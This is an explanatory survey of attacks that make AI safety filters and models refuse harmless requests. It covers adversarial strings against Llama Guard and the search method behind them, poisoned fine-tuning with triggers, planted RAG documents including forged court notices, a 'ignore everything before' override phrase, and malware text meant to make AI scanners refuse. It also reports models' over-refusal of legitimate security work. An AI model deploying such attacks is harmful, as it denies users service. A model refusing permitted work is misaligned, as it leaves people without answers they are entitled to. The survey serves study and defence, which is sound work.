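# Denial of service through safety filters: making language models refuse harmless requests

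## How a safety filter's false alarm becomes a denial of service

A denial-of-service attack stops legitimate users from getting a service. The classic version floods a website with traffic until it can no longer respond. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be attacked less noticeably through their safeguards. Most of these models come with a safeguard that makes the service refuse unsafe requests, such as one for help building a bomb, but safeguards sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake. An attacker who can cause that mistake every time a particular person uses the service cuts that person off, while the servers run normally and other customers get their answers.

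*Safeguard is a Double-edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) named this attack and measured it, using short strings of text that make Meta's Llama Guard filters block safe requests. Other researchers have produced the same effect by planting documents in a database that a model consults. Until 2026, a documented test string could also stop Anthropic's Claude.

### From typed request to refusal

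A safeguard can be a separate program or part of the model itself, and many services use both. A guard model is a second model that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta built one, Llama Guard, by fine-tuning (training further) its general-purpose Llama model. Llama Guard receives an instruction to look for unsafe content, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation to check. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a code for each category that the conversation violates. Developers train a safety-aligned model, by contrast, to decline harmful requests itself. According to *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), alignment shapes a model's general behaviour in advance, while a guard judges each specific case as it arrives.

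Suppose someone types a maths problem into a chat program. The program (the client) combines the problem with a prompt template, which is stored text that might tell the model to act as a patient tutor and show its working. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues assume, the template sits in a configuration file and never appears in the chat window. The client sends the combined text to the provider's server, where the guard model labels it as a whole. If the label is "safe", the text goes to the main model, which answers the problem or refuses if its own safety training reacts to something in the text. If the label is "unsafe", the main model never receives the problem. The user sees a refusal to a harmless question, and nothing on the screen indicates that the template could be responsible.

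The filter is vulnerable because it judges the text as a whole, regardless of who wrote each part. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, the user's text included a logic puzzle about assigning seven employees to three departments. When a few broken words were added at the end, Llama Guard 3 labelled the text unsafe, in the child exploitation category.

### False positives, with and without an attacker

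That verdict is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard treats as unsafe. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. Most research on attacking safeguards concerns false negatives, because jailbreaks depend on them. A jailbreaker is a user who words a harmful request so that the safeguard misses it and the model answers. A denial-of-service attacker instead tries to make the model refuse another user's harmless request. Reducing one error can increase the other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a study of why models refuse too much, notes that stronger safety training can make a model substantially less usable.

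Many false positives occur without an attacker. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional intruders. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the rate from 11.2% to 30.5%, and telling the model that the work was authorised made refusal even more likely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that such errors arise because safety training ties refusal to harmless cues that happen to accompany harmful requests. If that is right, an attacker can find these existing cues and pack them into a small space without having to create a new weakness.

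Campbell and colleagues call what they measured a "safety-induced denial-of-service", and Campbell (2026) used the phrase in a headline in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. This usage blurs the distinction between ordinary over-refusal and an attack. Ordinary over-refusal affects people whose work sounds dangerous (the same models refused none of the requests about reading log files), and they can often get around it by rewording the question. In an attack, the text that triggers the refusal is included with every request, whatever the subject, so rewording the question does not remove it.

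Denial of service also has an older meaning in this field, which is overwhelming a system's resources. Xu and Parhi (2025) define it this way in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* and list the safeguard attack as a separate type. The usual way to exhaust a language model's resources is to make it write at great length, since each extra word takes up processor time that other customers are waiting for. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *NaturalSloth*, did this with ordinary-looking instructions that set impractical, meaningless tasks. Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to guards that reason before they rule, making them deliberate at length. A false positive instead produces a short refusal that takes little computation, so a provider watching for overloaded machines would have little to notice.

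### The attacker's goal

Zhang and colleagues write the aim as a condition on the filter. Let $f$ be the safeguard, returning 1 for a text it treats as unsafe and 0 otherwise. Let $m_u$ be what the user types, $m_t$ the template, and $\oplus$ the operation of joining them. The attacker may alter the template, which turns it into $g(m_t)$, or tamper with the safeguard, which turns it into $f'$. For a set $M$ of safe requests, the attacker wants

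$$\forall m_u \in M:\quad f(m_u \oplus m_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f'(m_u \oplus g(m_t)) = 1.$$

In the attacker's ideal case, every safe request in the set gets through before the attack and none gets through after it. The first condition excludes requests that the safeguard would have refused anyway. In practice, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of otherwise answered requests that are refused under attack.

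The attacker's text must work across a whole set of requests because the attacker does not write them. A jailbreaker controls the full text and can adjust it until one version works, but here the attacker must fix a piece of text before the user adds a request on a subject the attacker cannot foresee. The attacker therefore tests candidates on a sample of typical safe requests, mixing mathematics, programming and logic for a general chatbot, or using only programming for a coding assistant. A client may put the template before or after the user's words, so a careful attacker looks for text that works in either place, or even in the middle.

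Zhang and colleagues want the text pasted into the template to be short, free of toxic words and distant in meaning from known harmful content. A plainly worded demand for bomb-making instructions might also get requests blocked, but a user who opened the file would spot it at once. They compare a 75-character passage of that kind with a 30-character run of broken words, and prefer the broken words. They say only that this lowers the chance of detection, which seems right, since anyone who reads a configuration file closely would still find gibberish odd, though more like a glitch than a threat.

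### Four attackers and what each needs

The October 2024 version of the paper dealt with an attacker who knows the safeguard's parameters, the numbers set during training. The April 2025 revision by Zhang and colleagues describes four forms of the attack.

| Attacker | What the attacker alters | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box injection | The template | The safeguard's parameters, and a way to put text into the target's requests |
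| Black-box injection | The template | The safeguard's outputs only, and a way to put text into the target's requests |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | The model | A way to add examples to the data used for further training |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger | The model, and the request that carries the trigger | The same hold on training data, and a way to get the trigger into the target's requests |

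Anyone can get white-box access to Llama Guard by downloading it. If a provider runs an unmodified copy, attackers can test their text on an identical one. Against a closed system, an attacker can try different wordings and see which are blocked, or prepare the text on a surrogate model (one the attacker can use freely) and hope that it also works on the target.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training data rather than with a request. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a forerunner, an "over-refusal attack" in which doctored training examples taught models to refuse harmless questions. The models also refused questions that were not in the training data, and gave plausible reasons. A provider would soon notice a model that refused all its users, but an attacker can avoid this by using a trigger. The model then behaves normally unless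 a request contains a chosen phrase, and only people whose requests contain it lose the service.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because it requires control over training. The real cases that NIST lists, among them Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Outsiders can't influence a model this way if a company fine-tunes it on its own data. Zhang and colleagues name two attackers who are better placed, an employee with access to the training set and someone who compromises an outside firm that does the fine-tuning.

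### How the text gets in

The injection attacks need a route into the user's requests, such as a flaw in the client software. Zhang and colleagues point to dozens of previously unknown flaws found in language-model clients within a year, including one in Vanna, a database tool, that could give an intruder full control of the system. Some flaws of this kind let an outsider write to files, which can include templates.

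An attacker can also avoid relying on a flaw by publishing a useful-looking template that contains the harmful string. People share templates online because a good one improves a model's answers, and many clients let users paste in their own. An innocuous appearance matters most in this attack, since the victim may read the template before adopting it.

Text can also arrive through an agent, a system in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. If one step appends a file's contents to the model's input, whoever controls the file controls part of the request.

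Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with AnythingLLM, a framework for building applications on top of language models. Their example application solves maths problems, with Llama 3 as the main model and Llama Guard 3 as the filter, both on a remote server. Users can change the template on a settings page or in local files. When the template contained an adversarial string of ordinary English words, almost every request failed. The example assumes the string is already in place. As evidence that an attacker could break in to put it there, Zhang and colleagues cite the public record, which listed 46 vulnerabilities in AnythingLLM, most of them involving illegitimate access to files.

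### Could such an attacker do worse?

An attacker who can rewrite files on a victim's computer could often gain more by stealing data or demanding a ransom. Even one who only wants to stop the victim from using a chatbot could delete the program. Zhang and colleagues reply that an injected string is stealthier than shutting down the client. This argument has some merit, because a user whose program won't start will look for a fault on the computer, while a user who gets a refusal will probably take it for the provider's policy and complain to the provider, even though its servers are working normally.

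The stealth has limits, though. The cause is hidden, but users can still see that a chatbot is refusing nearly everything, which gives them reason to investigate. Zhang and colleagues themselves advise users who see many failures to inspect their templates by hand. Their reply explains why a saboteur might choose this method, but not why an intruder with full control of a machine would settle for sabotage.

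The objection is much weaker when the attacker doesn't have to break in. The publisher of a booby-trapped template never touches the victim's computer. Attackers also don't need to break in to target retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents from a database and gives them to a model along with the user's question. Anyone who can add a document to the database can put text in front of the model. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses such documents to exploit models' safety alignment and block answers.

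Criminals have already used the idea against automated security checks. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that hides in packages of JavaScript code. Many development teams now have a language model read such packages before they trust them. The malicious file opened with text made to resemble classified weapons documents, so that the scanner would refuse before it reached the harmful code. Computers skip this text when they run the program, but a model reads it first. The attackers had no access to the scanner and their aim was to get past it, so what else they could have done to it is irrelevant here.

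Cohen, a researcher at the security firm JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every configuration. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the concealed code. In the blocked cases, partial responses showed that the model was already identifying the suspicious code when the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. The test covered only one file and one month's settings, and vendors adjust their filters.

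The trick also depends on how the scanner's owner treats a refusal. Conventional detection, which matches known patterns or watches how a program behaves, still works on such files, according to an analysis reproduced in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). The danger arises when a pipeline relies on the model alone and treats a refusal as "nothing found". Cohen advises counting a refusal as a missing result and passing the file to other tools or to a person.

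## Short strings that make Llama Guard block safe requests

The paper by Zhang and colleagues appeared in October 2025 at LAMPS, a workshop of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a year after the first preprint. In its main result, a string of about 30 characters placed after the user's words makes Llama Guard 3 reject 97.4% of safe requests.

Llama Guard rarely blocks safe requests when no attacker is involved. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which compares filters for encrypted chat services, reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%).

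### Shrinking a harmful sentence

The search starts with an openly harmful sentence that Llama Guard correctly classifies as unsafe. Most of the effort then goes into making the sentence shorter and harder to recognise while ensuring that it still triggers the guard.

The program needs some safe requests to practise on (12 by default) and a stock of openly harmful sentences. Zhang and colleagues took 100 short ones from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards. The program picks the sentence that works best and then runs 50 rounds of four steps:

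1. Make 24 new versions by swapping tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.
2. Make 8 shorter versions by deleting tokens.
3. Throw out every version that fails to get more than 60% of the practice requests labelled unsafe.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss, a score that combines effectiveness with stealth.

At the end it returns the lowest-scoring string from any round.

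The program chooses the swaps with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a method that Andy Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 for jailbreaks. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and its output changes smoothly with those numbers. The program can therefore use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the string would most increase the probability of the answer "unsafe". The estimate is rough because swapping one token for another isn't a small change, so the program has to run the promising swaps through the guard to measure their actual effect. An optional filter keeps out special characters or toxic words.

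The deletions use attention values, which measure how heavily the model draws on each token when it produces its answer. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention between token $i$ of the string and token $j$ of the answer, the paper gives the chance of deleting token $i$ as

$$P(\text{delete } i) = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_j \alpha_{kj}}.$$

This looks like a mistake, because a token with 60% of the attention would have a 60% chance of deletion, whereas according to the accompanying text, unimportant tokens should be deleted first. The later steps would hide much of the effect, since a version that has lost its key word will usually fail the 60% test. Still, the formula and the description can't both match the program that produced the results.

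For a string $s$, a starting sentence $s_0$ and a set $M$ of practice requests, the loss is

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \text{CE}(m \oplus s) + 0.0001 \times \text{length}(s)^2 + 0.1 \times \text{similarity}(s, s_0).$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the guard gives "unsafe" a high probability. Length is measured in characters, and a separate language model scores how close the string's meaning is to that of the starting sentence.

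Plain GCG produced strings averaging 179 characters against Llama Guard 3, which gives a length term of $0.0001 \times 179^2$, or about 3.2. The full method reduced the average to 40 characters and the term to about 0.16. The similarity term can hardly exceed 0.1, so length matters far more than meaning when the string is long. Because the length is squared, removing one character also has less effect as the string gets shorter, lowering the term by about 0.036 at 179 characters but only 0.008 at 40.

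One published run starts with an instruction about setting off a bomb in a crowded place. The program removes the word "bomb" by round 4 and the last trace of explosives by round 30, replacing them with fragments that mean nothing together. In round 33 it adds a word for a sexual crime, which stays to the end and may be why Llama Guard 3 classified the result as child exploitation.

So the finished string contains an openly toxic word, which a stealthy attacker wants to avoid. That run banned only special characters. When Zhang and colleagues also banned a list of toxic words, the average string length rose from 30 characters to 49, and the strings still made Llama Guard block 97.6% of requests.

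### Results on three versions of Llama Guard

The safe requests came from public collections of everyday questions, programming tasks, and exam problems in mathematics, logic and reading. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of them for the search and kept 20% for testing. They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results. For the guard models, a success is an "unsafe" verdict on a safe test request. The table gives the percentage success rates of strings meant to work on all kinds of task.

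| Position of the string | Excluded from the string | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 96.3 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Start | Nothing | 68.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| Random | Nothing | 53.5 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| End | Special characters | 93.1 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| End | Special characters, toxic words | 81.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Random | Special characters, toxic words | 39.3 | 64.8 | 81.8 |

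Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard became more vulnerable as Meta developed it. But the first and third versions differ by only 2.5 percentage points when an unrestricted string is placed at the end of the request. The gap is much larger for strings at the start (26 points) and at random positions (30 points), and it widens when the strings can't contain toxic words.

The trend may also have a more favourable explanation. Every string is derived from a harmful request, which a guard should detect wherever it appears, and Llama Guard 3 may be better at detecting what remains of that request in the middle of a long text. It still rejects the user's harmless maths problem, so the same improvement could make a guard both better at detecting harmful requests and easier to abuse.

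It is less clear why the strings work best at the end of the text. Other safeguards show a similar pattern. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave two harmless exam questions in one prompt to a Llama 3 model with extra training against planted instructions. The model refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. They attribute this to the training data, in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. In chat models, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, found that a short fixed string lowered scores on ordinary tasks by an average of 40.2 points when placed at the end of a prompt, compared with 25.1 at the start. Their strings caused wrong and badly formatted answers as well as refusals, so the effect of position isn't limited to safety filters.

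The attack also works better on short user requests, such as everyday questions of under 300 characters, than on logic and programming problems of over 1,000. A template for a general chatbot is therefore easier to attack than one for a coding assistant that receives whole files.

### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker without the guard's parameters can't use gradients or attention values. The black-box version of the search instead swaps, deletes and reorders whole words at random, and scores each result by how many practice requests it gets blocked. It also lowers the threshold for keeping a candidate from 60% to 10%, because random changes rarely score well at first. Still, its strings made Llama Guard 3 block 85.1% of requests when added to the end of the prompt.

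That is a large share of what the white-box search achieved, which is evidence that keeping the guard's parameters secret would not solve the problem. The attacker still needs to send many trial requests and see the verdicts, though, and a provider might notice near-identical texts that keep setting off the filter.

The attack worked less often on commercial chat models, where the safeguard is the model's own safety training and the attack succeeds if the model refuses to answer. Black-box strings at the end of the request succeeded 52.7% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 15.5% of the time on the newer GPT-4o.

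Zhang and colleagues also tested strings prepared on Llama Guard 3 against other models without adapting them. The strings blocked 65.8% of requests to Llama Guard 2, which has a similar origin, 27.8% to the first Llama Guard, and 0.7% to GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The rate on GPT-4o mini rose to 44.4% when the string opened with a phrase telling the model to ignore everything before it. With that phrase, the model may drop the user's question and refuse only what remains. The user still gets no answer, but the higher rate is better evidence of how readily the model follows planted instructions than of false positives.

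### Poisoned training and the question of reasoning

After fine-tuning on poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe requests, or 77.8% of those that contained a chosen trigger phrase. The revised paper rounds the higher figure to 78% and calls it a universal rate of refusal. That rate holds across subjects, but to reach it the attacker must also get the trigger into the victim's requests. GPT-4o was much less affected, refusing 2.3% of safe requests without a trigger and 12.5% with one.

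Zhang and colleagues say GPT-4o resists the attack because of its reasoning, and they call it a reasoning model. That term usually means a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, and GPT-4o isn't one. It also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, including its size and safety training, and no experiment in the paper separates these possible causes.

Guards that check pictures as well as text allow a more direct comparison. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made barely noticeable changes to harmless photographs so that a guard would reject any request that included them. The method adjusts the pixels until the guard's internal representation of the photograph resembles those of many unsafe images. It caused false alarms in 79% to 86% of cases on three guards, including Llama Guard 3 Vision. On ShieldVLM, a guard that reasons about the picture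 and the text together, the rate was 76% to 77%, so reasoning seems to have helped a little at most. A reasoning guard for text might do better, because an attacker can adjust pixels far more finely than words.

Guards that reason are also vulnerable to a stalling attack. Zhou and colleagues planted text that imitates the guard's checklist, with a long list of risks to assess and instructions not to take shortcuts. The guard works through the list before deciding. In a system of several cooperating agents, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal.

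Zhou and colleagues found that the extra delay doesn't depend on a model being built to reason. In a test with web pages, the same text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 6.9. They think the underlying weakness is that models obey instructions, and they report that more capable guards can fall into longer loops for much the same reason.

A time limit turns this delay back into a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues gave the web guard 30 seconds and blocked any action it hadn't cleared by then, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions. When they let uncleared actions through instead, the agent submitted a payment that no guard had reviewed.

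### What the tested defences cost

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences against strings placed at the end of the request, both originally designed to stop jailbreaks.

The random perturbation defence makes many copies of a request, here 31, and slightly alters each one by inserting characters, replacing them or overwriting a stretch of text. The guard judges each copy, and the majority verdict is final. The changes leave an ordinary question understandable but should disable these strings, which depend on exact tokens.

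Inserting or replacing characters barely impaired the guard's normal work, but the attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time. This may be because the strings keep some recognisable harmful words, which can still look harmful when misspelt.

In resilient optimisation, the defender uses the attacker's own technique to search for a second string that cancels the effect of hostile ones, and attaches it to the end of every request. This defence and the overwriting form of perturbation worked better, cutting the attack's success rate to as little as 40%. But even with no attacker present, they lowered the guard's true positive rate (the share of harmful requests that it catches) to below 30% and raised its false positive rate above 10%.

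Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. If the guard catches 30% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, the best values those limits allow, it catches 3 of the 10 harmful requests and refuses 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 99 of its 102 refusals are mistakes. At the 1.83% rate that *HE-Guardrail* reports for an ordinary Llama Guard, it would refuse about 18 harmless requests.

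A provider would do less damage by leaving the guard unchanged than by using this defence. The attack blocks only one person's requests. With the defence, the guard refuses a tenth of all users' requests every day, and the person under attack still has about 40% of theirs blocked.

Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it more important to keep the string out through ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing. A user who suspects the template can test it by sending the same question with and without it. If only the version with the template fails, the template is probably the cause.

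Cleaning the input also gives only partial protection against altered pictures. Shi and colleagues compressed, smoothed or blurred their altered photographs before passing them to the guard. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, this lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%. Switching to another guard helped much more, since pictures made for one guard worked on the others less than 4% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which guard a service runs would therefore rarely succeed with this method.

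### Training guards to ignore trigger words

Another approach is to correct the guard's biases before an attacker exploits them. The clearest work on this concerns prompt guards, small filters that look for planted instructions rather than harmful subjects. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that single words can trigger these filters. For example, a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code could be flagged because "ignore" is common in real attacks.

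The NotInject test consists of 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three trigger words. None of the four open prompt guards tested classified more than 60% of them correctly, while random guessing would get 50%, but Llama Guard 3 did well.

Their remedy starts by feeding an ordinary trained filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any that the filter flags must reflect a bias. A language model then writes 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, which they add to the training data. The retrained filter averaged over 83% accuracy across harmless, hostile and trigger-word inputs, and ran on a small model.

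Later tests suggest that vendors have made uneven progress. Li, Yu and colleagues tested several prompt guards on 113 harmless sentences with three trigger words each. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 rejected 11.5% of them, the second version of ProtectAI's filter 53.9% and the commercial Lakera Guard 58.5%. With the trigger words removed, Prompt Guard 2 rejected only 1.7% and ProtectAI's filter 23.8%. Lakera Guard still rejected 47.7%, so most of its false alarms must have some other cause, and training against trigger words would not prevent them.

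A guard that only has to predict a one-word verdict can rely on a few telling phrases. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guard, LLaDA-Guard, to fill in hidden parts of the text. It does this twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, and the verdict is whichever assumption predicts the hidden words better. Every word therefore counts towards the verdict. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject. On the NotInject sentences with three trigger words, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.88% (one sentence in 113) and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.65%.

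These scores are good, but Llama Guard 3 rejects 97.4% of safe requests under attack. NotInject contains natural sentences, and an attacker can also search for strings that aren't natural sentences. A guard can also have a low rate of false alarms simply because it blocks very little, including harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

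Retraining on biased tokens might still make the attacker's search harder, since some of the strings rely on a few alarming words. But Li and Liu's check examines tokens one at a time, while the attacker searches for combinations. The attacker can also rerun the search on the retrained guard, so a fair test of this defence would have to do the same.

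## Planted documents that make question-answering systems refuse

Suppose residents can add pages to a town's local-history website, and a chatbot answers questions from those pages. A visitor asks who built the clock in the market hall. Because the chatbot uses RAG, a retriever converts the question and every page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The retriever picks the few pages, often five, whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model then reads those pages and names the clockmaker. Someone who wants to hide the name can't delete the page that gives it, but can add another page that stops the model from answering.

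This blocking document must meet two conditions, which Li and colleagues, the designers of an attack called TabooRAG, write in roughly this form:

$$d \in R(q, K \cup \{d\}; k) \quad\text{and}\quad G(q, D) \in Y.$$

For the attack to work, the retriever must fetch the planted document for the user's question, and the model must then refuse to answer. Copying the question into the document is usually enough to get it fetched, so most of the research concerns what else to put in it. The rest of the text may be a string found by search, a harmful request, a false warning or, for Claude until 2026, a documented test string.

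Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov introduced this attack, which they call jamming, in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024). They suggested that a business owner could use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or an employee could use it to hide customers' complaints. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a wrong answer because nobody can fact-check it and "I don't know" is a common response from models.

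### Jamming by trial and error

Their document opens with the exact question, which the attacker must know in advance. The retriever fetched it for that question more than 97% of the time and never for any other test question. After the question come 50 tokens, all exclamation marks at first. The attacker's program picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there and asks the system the question with each version in the database in turn. It keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, then picks another position. This black-box search, called hill-climbing, took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries to the target system to block one question.

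In tests on six open models, the strings blocked between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, retriever and database. Shafran and colleagues count a question as blocked whenever the system fails to answer it, not only when it refuses on safety grounds.

Many of these failures may have little to do with safeguards. The search targeted three replies: that the documents contain too little information ("I don't know"), that an answer might encourage harmful content, or that an answer would be false or misleading. Only the second is a safety refusal, and targeting it worked about as well as targeting the first (an average of 51% against 50%). Jamming therefore seems to exploit a general tendency to decline, of which safety training is only one source.

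Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. Of three small models, Llama-2-7B scored highest for trustworthiness on the DecodingTrust benchmark and was the most vulnerable. They suggest that such benchmarks give higher scores to models that are reluctant to say anything unsafe, a reluctance that blocking documents exploit. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and the Mistral model on the benchmark's leaderboard was a modified version of the one they attacked.

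Strings made for one model rarely worked on another. They worked at most 19% of the time among the six models, and at most 13% of the time on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, strings made for Llama Guard 3 barely affected GPT-4o mini. One reason may be that the system's instructions, the question and four legitimate documents weaken the blocking document's effect.

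### Harmful requests and false warnings

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, a method that does not need the search. Each planted document contains the question, followed by an instruction to forget earlier details and answer a new question, such as how to build a bomb. In the clock example, the model would refuse to explain bomb-making and the visitor would learn nothing about the clock. The attacker never has to query the target, and one document can work for several similar questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, 785 documents in a database of 5.2 million reached 3,724 questions.

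MutedRAG blocked 94.7% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-3.5 and 79.3% on GPT-4. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it blocked only 25.4% on GPT-4.

Newer models mostly ignore the harmful request in a planted document. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on Natural Questions, it blocked 74.8% of questions on Llama-3-8B but 5.6% on GPT-5.2. The retriever still fetched the planted document for 94.4% of questions put to GPT-5.2, so the model was reading the harmful request and answering anyway. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches models to distinguish a user's instructions from those in a document.

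In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) disguised the instruction as a safety notice. The notice claims that the retrieved documents are distorted, tells the model to refuse for safety reasons and adds that the warning must stay in the filtered text. They reason that filters and models are less likely to discard a warning because it looks well-intentioned and urgent.

The table compares these attacks with TabooRAG on Natural Questions, with GPT-5.2 as the target. The last column gives the rate when Meta's Prompt-Guard screens new documents before they enter the database.

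| Attack | Document fetched (%) | Question blocked (%) | Blocked despite Prompt-Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 96.3 | 21.5 | 5.0 |
| MutedRAG | 94.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| False safety warning | 36.1 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| TabooRAG | 82.4 | 76.3 | 73.1 |

GPT-5.2 usually refused to answer when the retrieved documents included the false warning, but the retriever often left it out. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned it every time, and the warning blocked 87.7% of questions. Prompt-Guard reduced this rate to zero as well, because the warning contains an explicit instruction to refuse.

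### A forged reason to refuse

TabooRAG uses invented circumstances to make the question look dangerous or illegal to answer, without instructing the model to refuse. On the town website, the planted page might report that a court restricted publication of the clockmaker's name in March 2026, after strangers used it to find and threaten the family. A model that relies on this page may refuse to give the name because doing so appears to put someone at risk, even though another page gives it openly.

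Li and colleagues report a very similar case, in which a model declined to say who wrote a Britney Spears song after reading an invented notice that linked the songwriter's name to a harassment campaign.

The attacker prepares each document without contacting the target:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, writes four short articles to stand in for the documents that the target might fetch. Two of them contain an answer, which may be made up.
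2. The same model writes a planted document of about 100 words. It repeats the wording of the question and describes a physical danger, a risk of discrimination or a legal restriction, with invented records and recent dates.
3. A retriever ranks the five documents. If three or more of the articles rank above the planted document, the model writes a new one.
4. A surrogate model, by default DeepSeek-V3.2, answers the question from all five documents. If it refuses, the planted document is ready. If it answers, the writing model sees the reply and tries again.

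The program also keeps a library of approaches that have worked and suggests those used on similar questions. Removing the library lowered the success rate on GPT-5.2 with Natural Questions from 76.3% to 46.3%. The full program took an average of nine model calls to prepare a document, compared with 3,913 for jamming.

TabooRAG blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 68.5% of the questions in MS-MARCO, a set of web searches, and 94.5% of those in HotpotQA. Across nine models and the three sets of questions, the rate ranged from 46.0% to 94.5%. GPT-5.2 classified 85% of the questions as far from any risky subject.

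TabooRAG can make a model refuse even when it also receives documents that contain the answer. Li and colleagues gave the models every document known to answer each question from Natural Questions, alongside the planted one, and TabooRAG still blocked 77.8% of questions on GPT-5.2. The success rate of an older attack that plants five documents per question fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, so that attack had depended on displacing the documents that contain the answer.

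### Why the documents work on other models

Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train their models to treat much the same things as risky, including threats to people, discrimination and breaches of confidentiality, so a reason that makes one model refuse will probably make others refuse. A forged court notice is also more likely to work across models than a string of random tokens that exploits one model's quirks, because any language model can understand the notice.

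The 83.3% rate on GPT-5.2 probably overstates how well the documents transfer, because GPT-5.2 also wrote them, with instructions to draw on its own safety mechanisms. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents instead, again testing them on Llama-3-8B, the rate on GPT-5.2 fell to 62.0% and the rate on Qwen3-32B rose from 57.5% to 68.5%. Each model was blocked more often by its own documents than by the other model's. Still, 62.0% is far above any rate that jamming achieved on a model it hadn't been tuned for.

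Statistical evidence also suggests that the same documents tend to block different models. Li and colleagues predicted whether a document would block a given model using only that document's results on other developers' models. Given one document that blocked the model and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based on the words in the question and document did no better than chance when compared within the same model and set of questions.

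This doesn't establish that shared safety criteria are the cause. Some forged notices may simply be more convincing than others, or the honest documents beside them may be less clear. If safety criteria were the whole explanation, telling the models to be safe should make them easier to block, but a system prompt that stressed safety raised the attack's success rate on four of the nine models and lowered it on five.

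The success rate also includes any failure to answer, such as "I don't know", which the system's standard instructions tell the model to say when it can't find an answer. Li and colleagues removed that instruction and reran 212 such cases, and 206 became explicit refusals. They conclude that the models had mostly been refusing to prevent harm. That is plausible, but a model without the stock phrase must report missing information some other way, and it could do so with an explicit refusal unrelated to safety.

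*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies a milder failure, in which the model acknowledges the question but gives no definite answer, mentions conflicting sources and recommends looking elsewhere. A provider that monitors only refusals would miss this failure.

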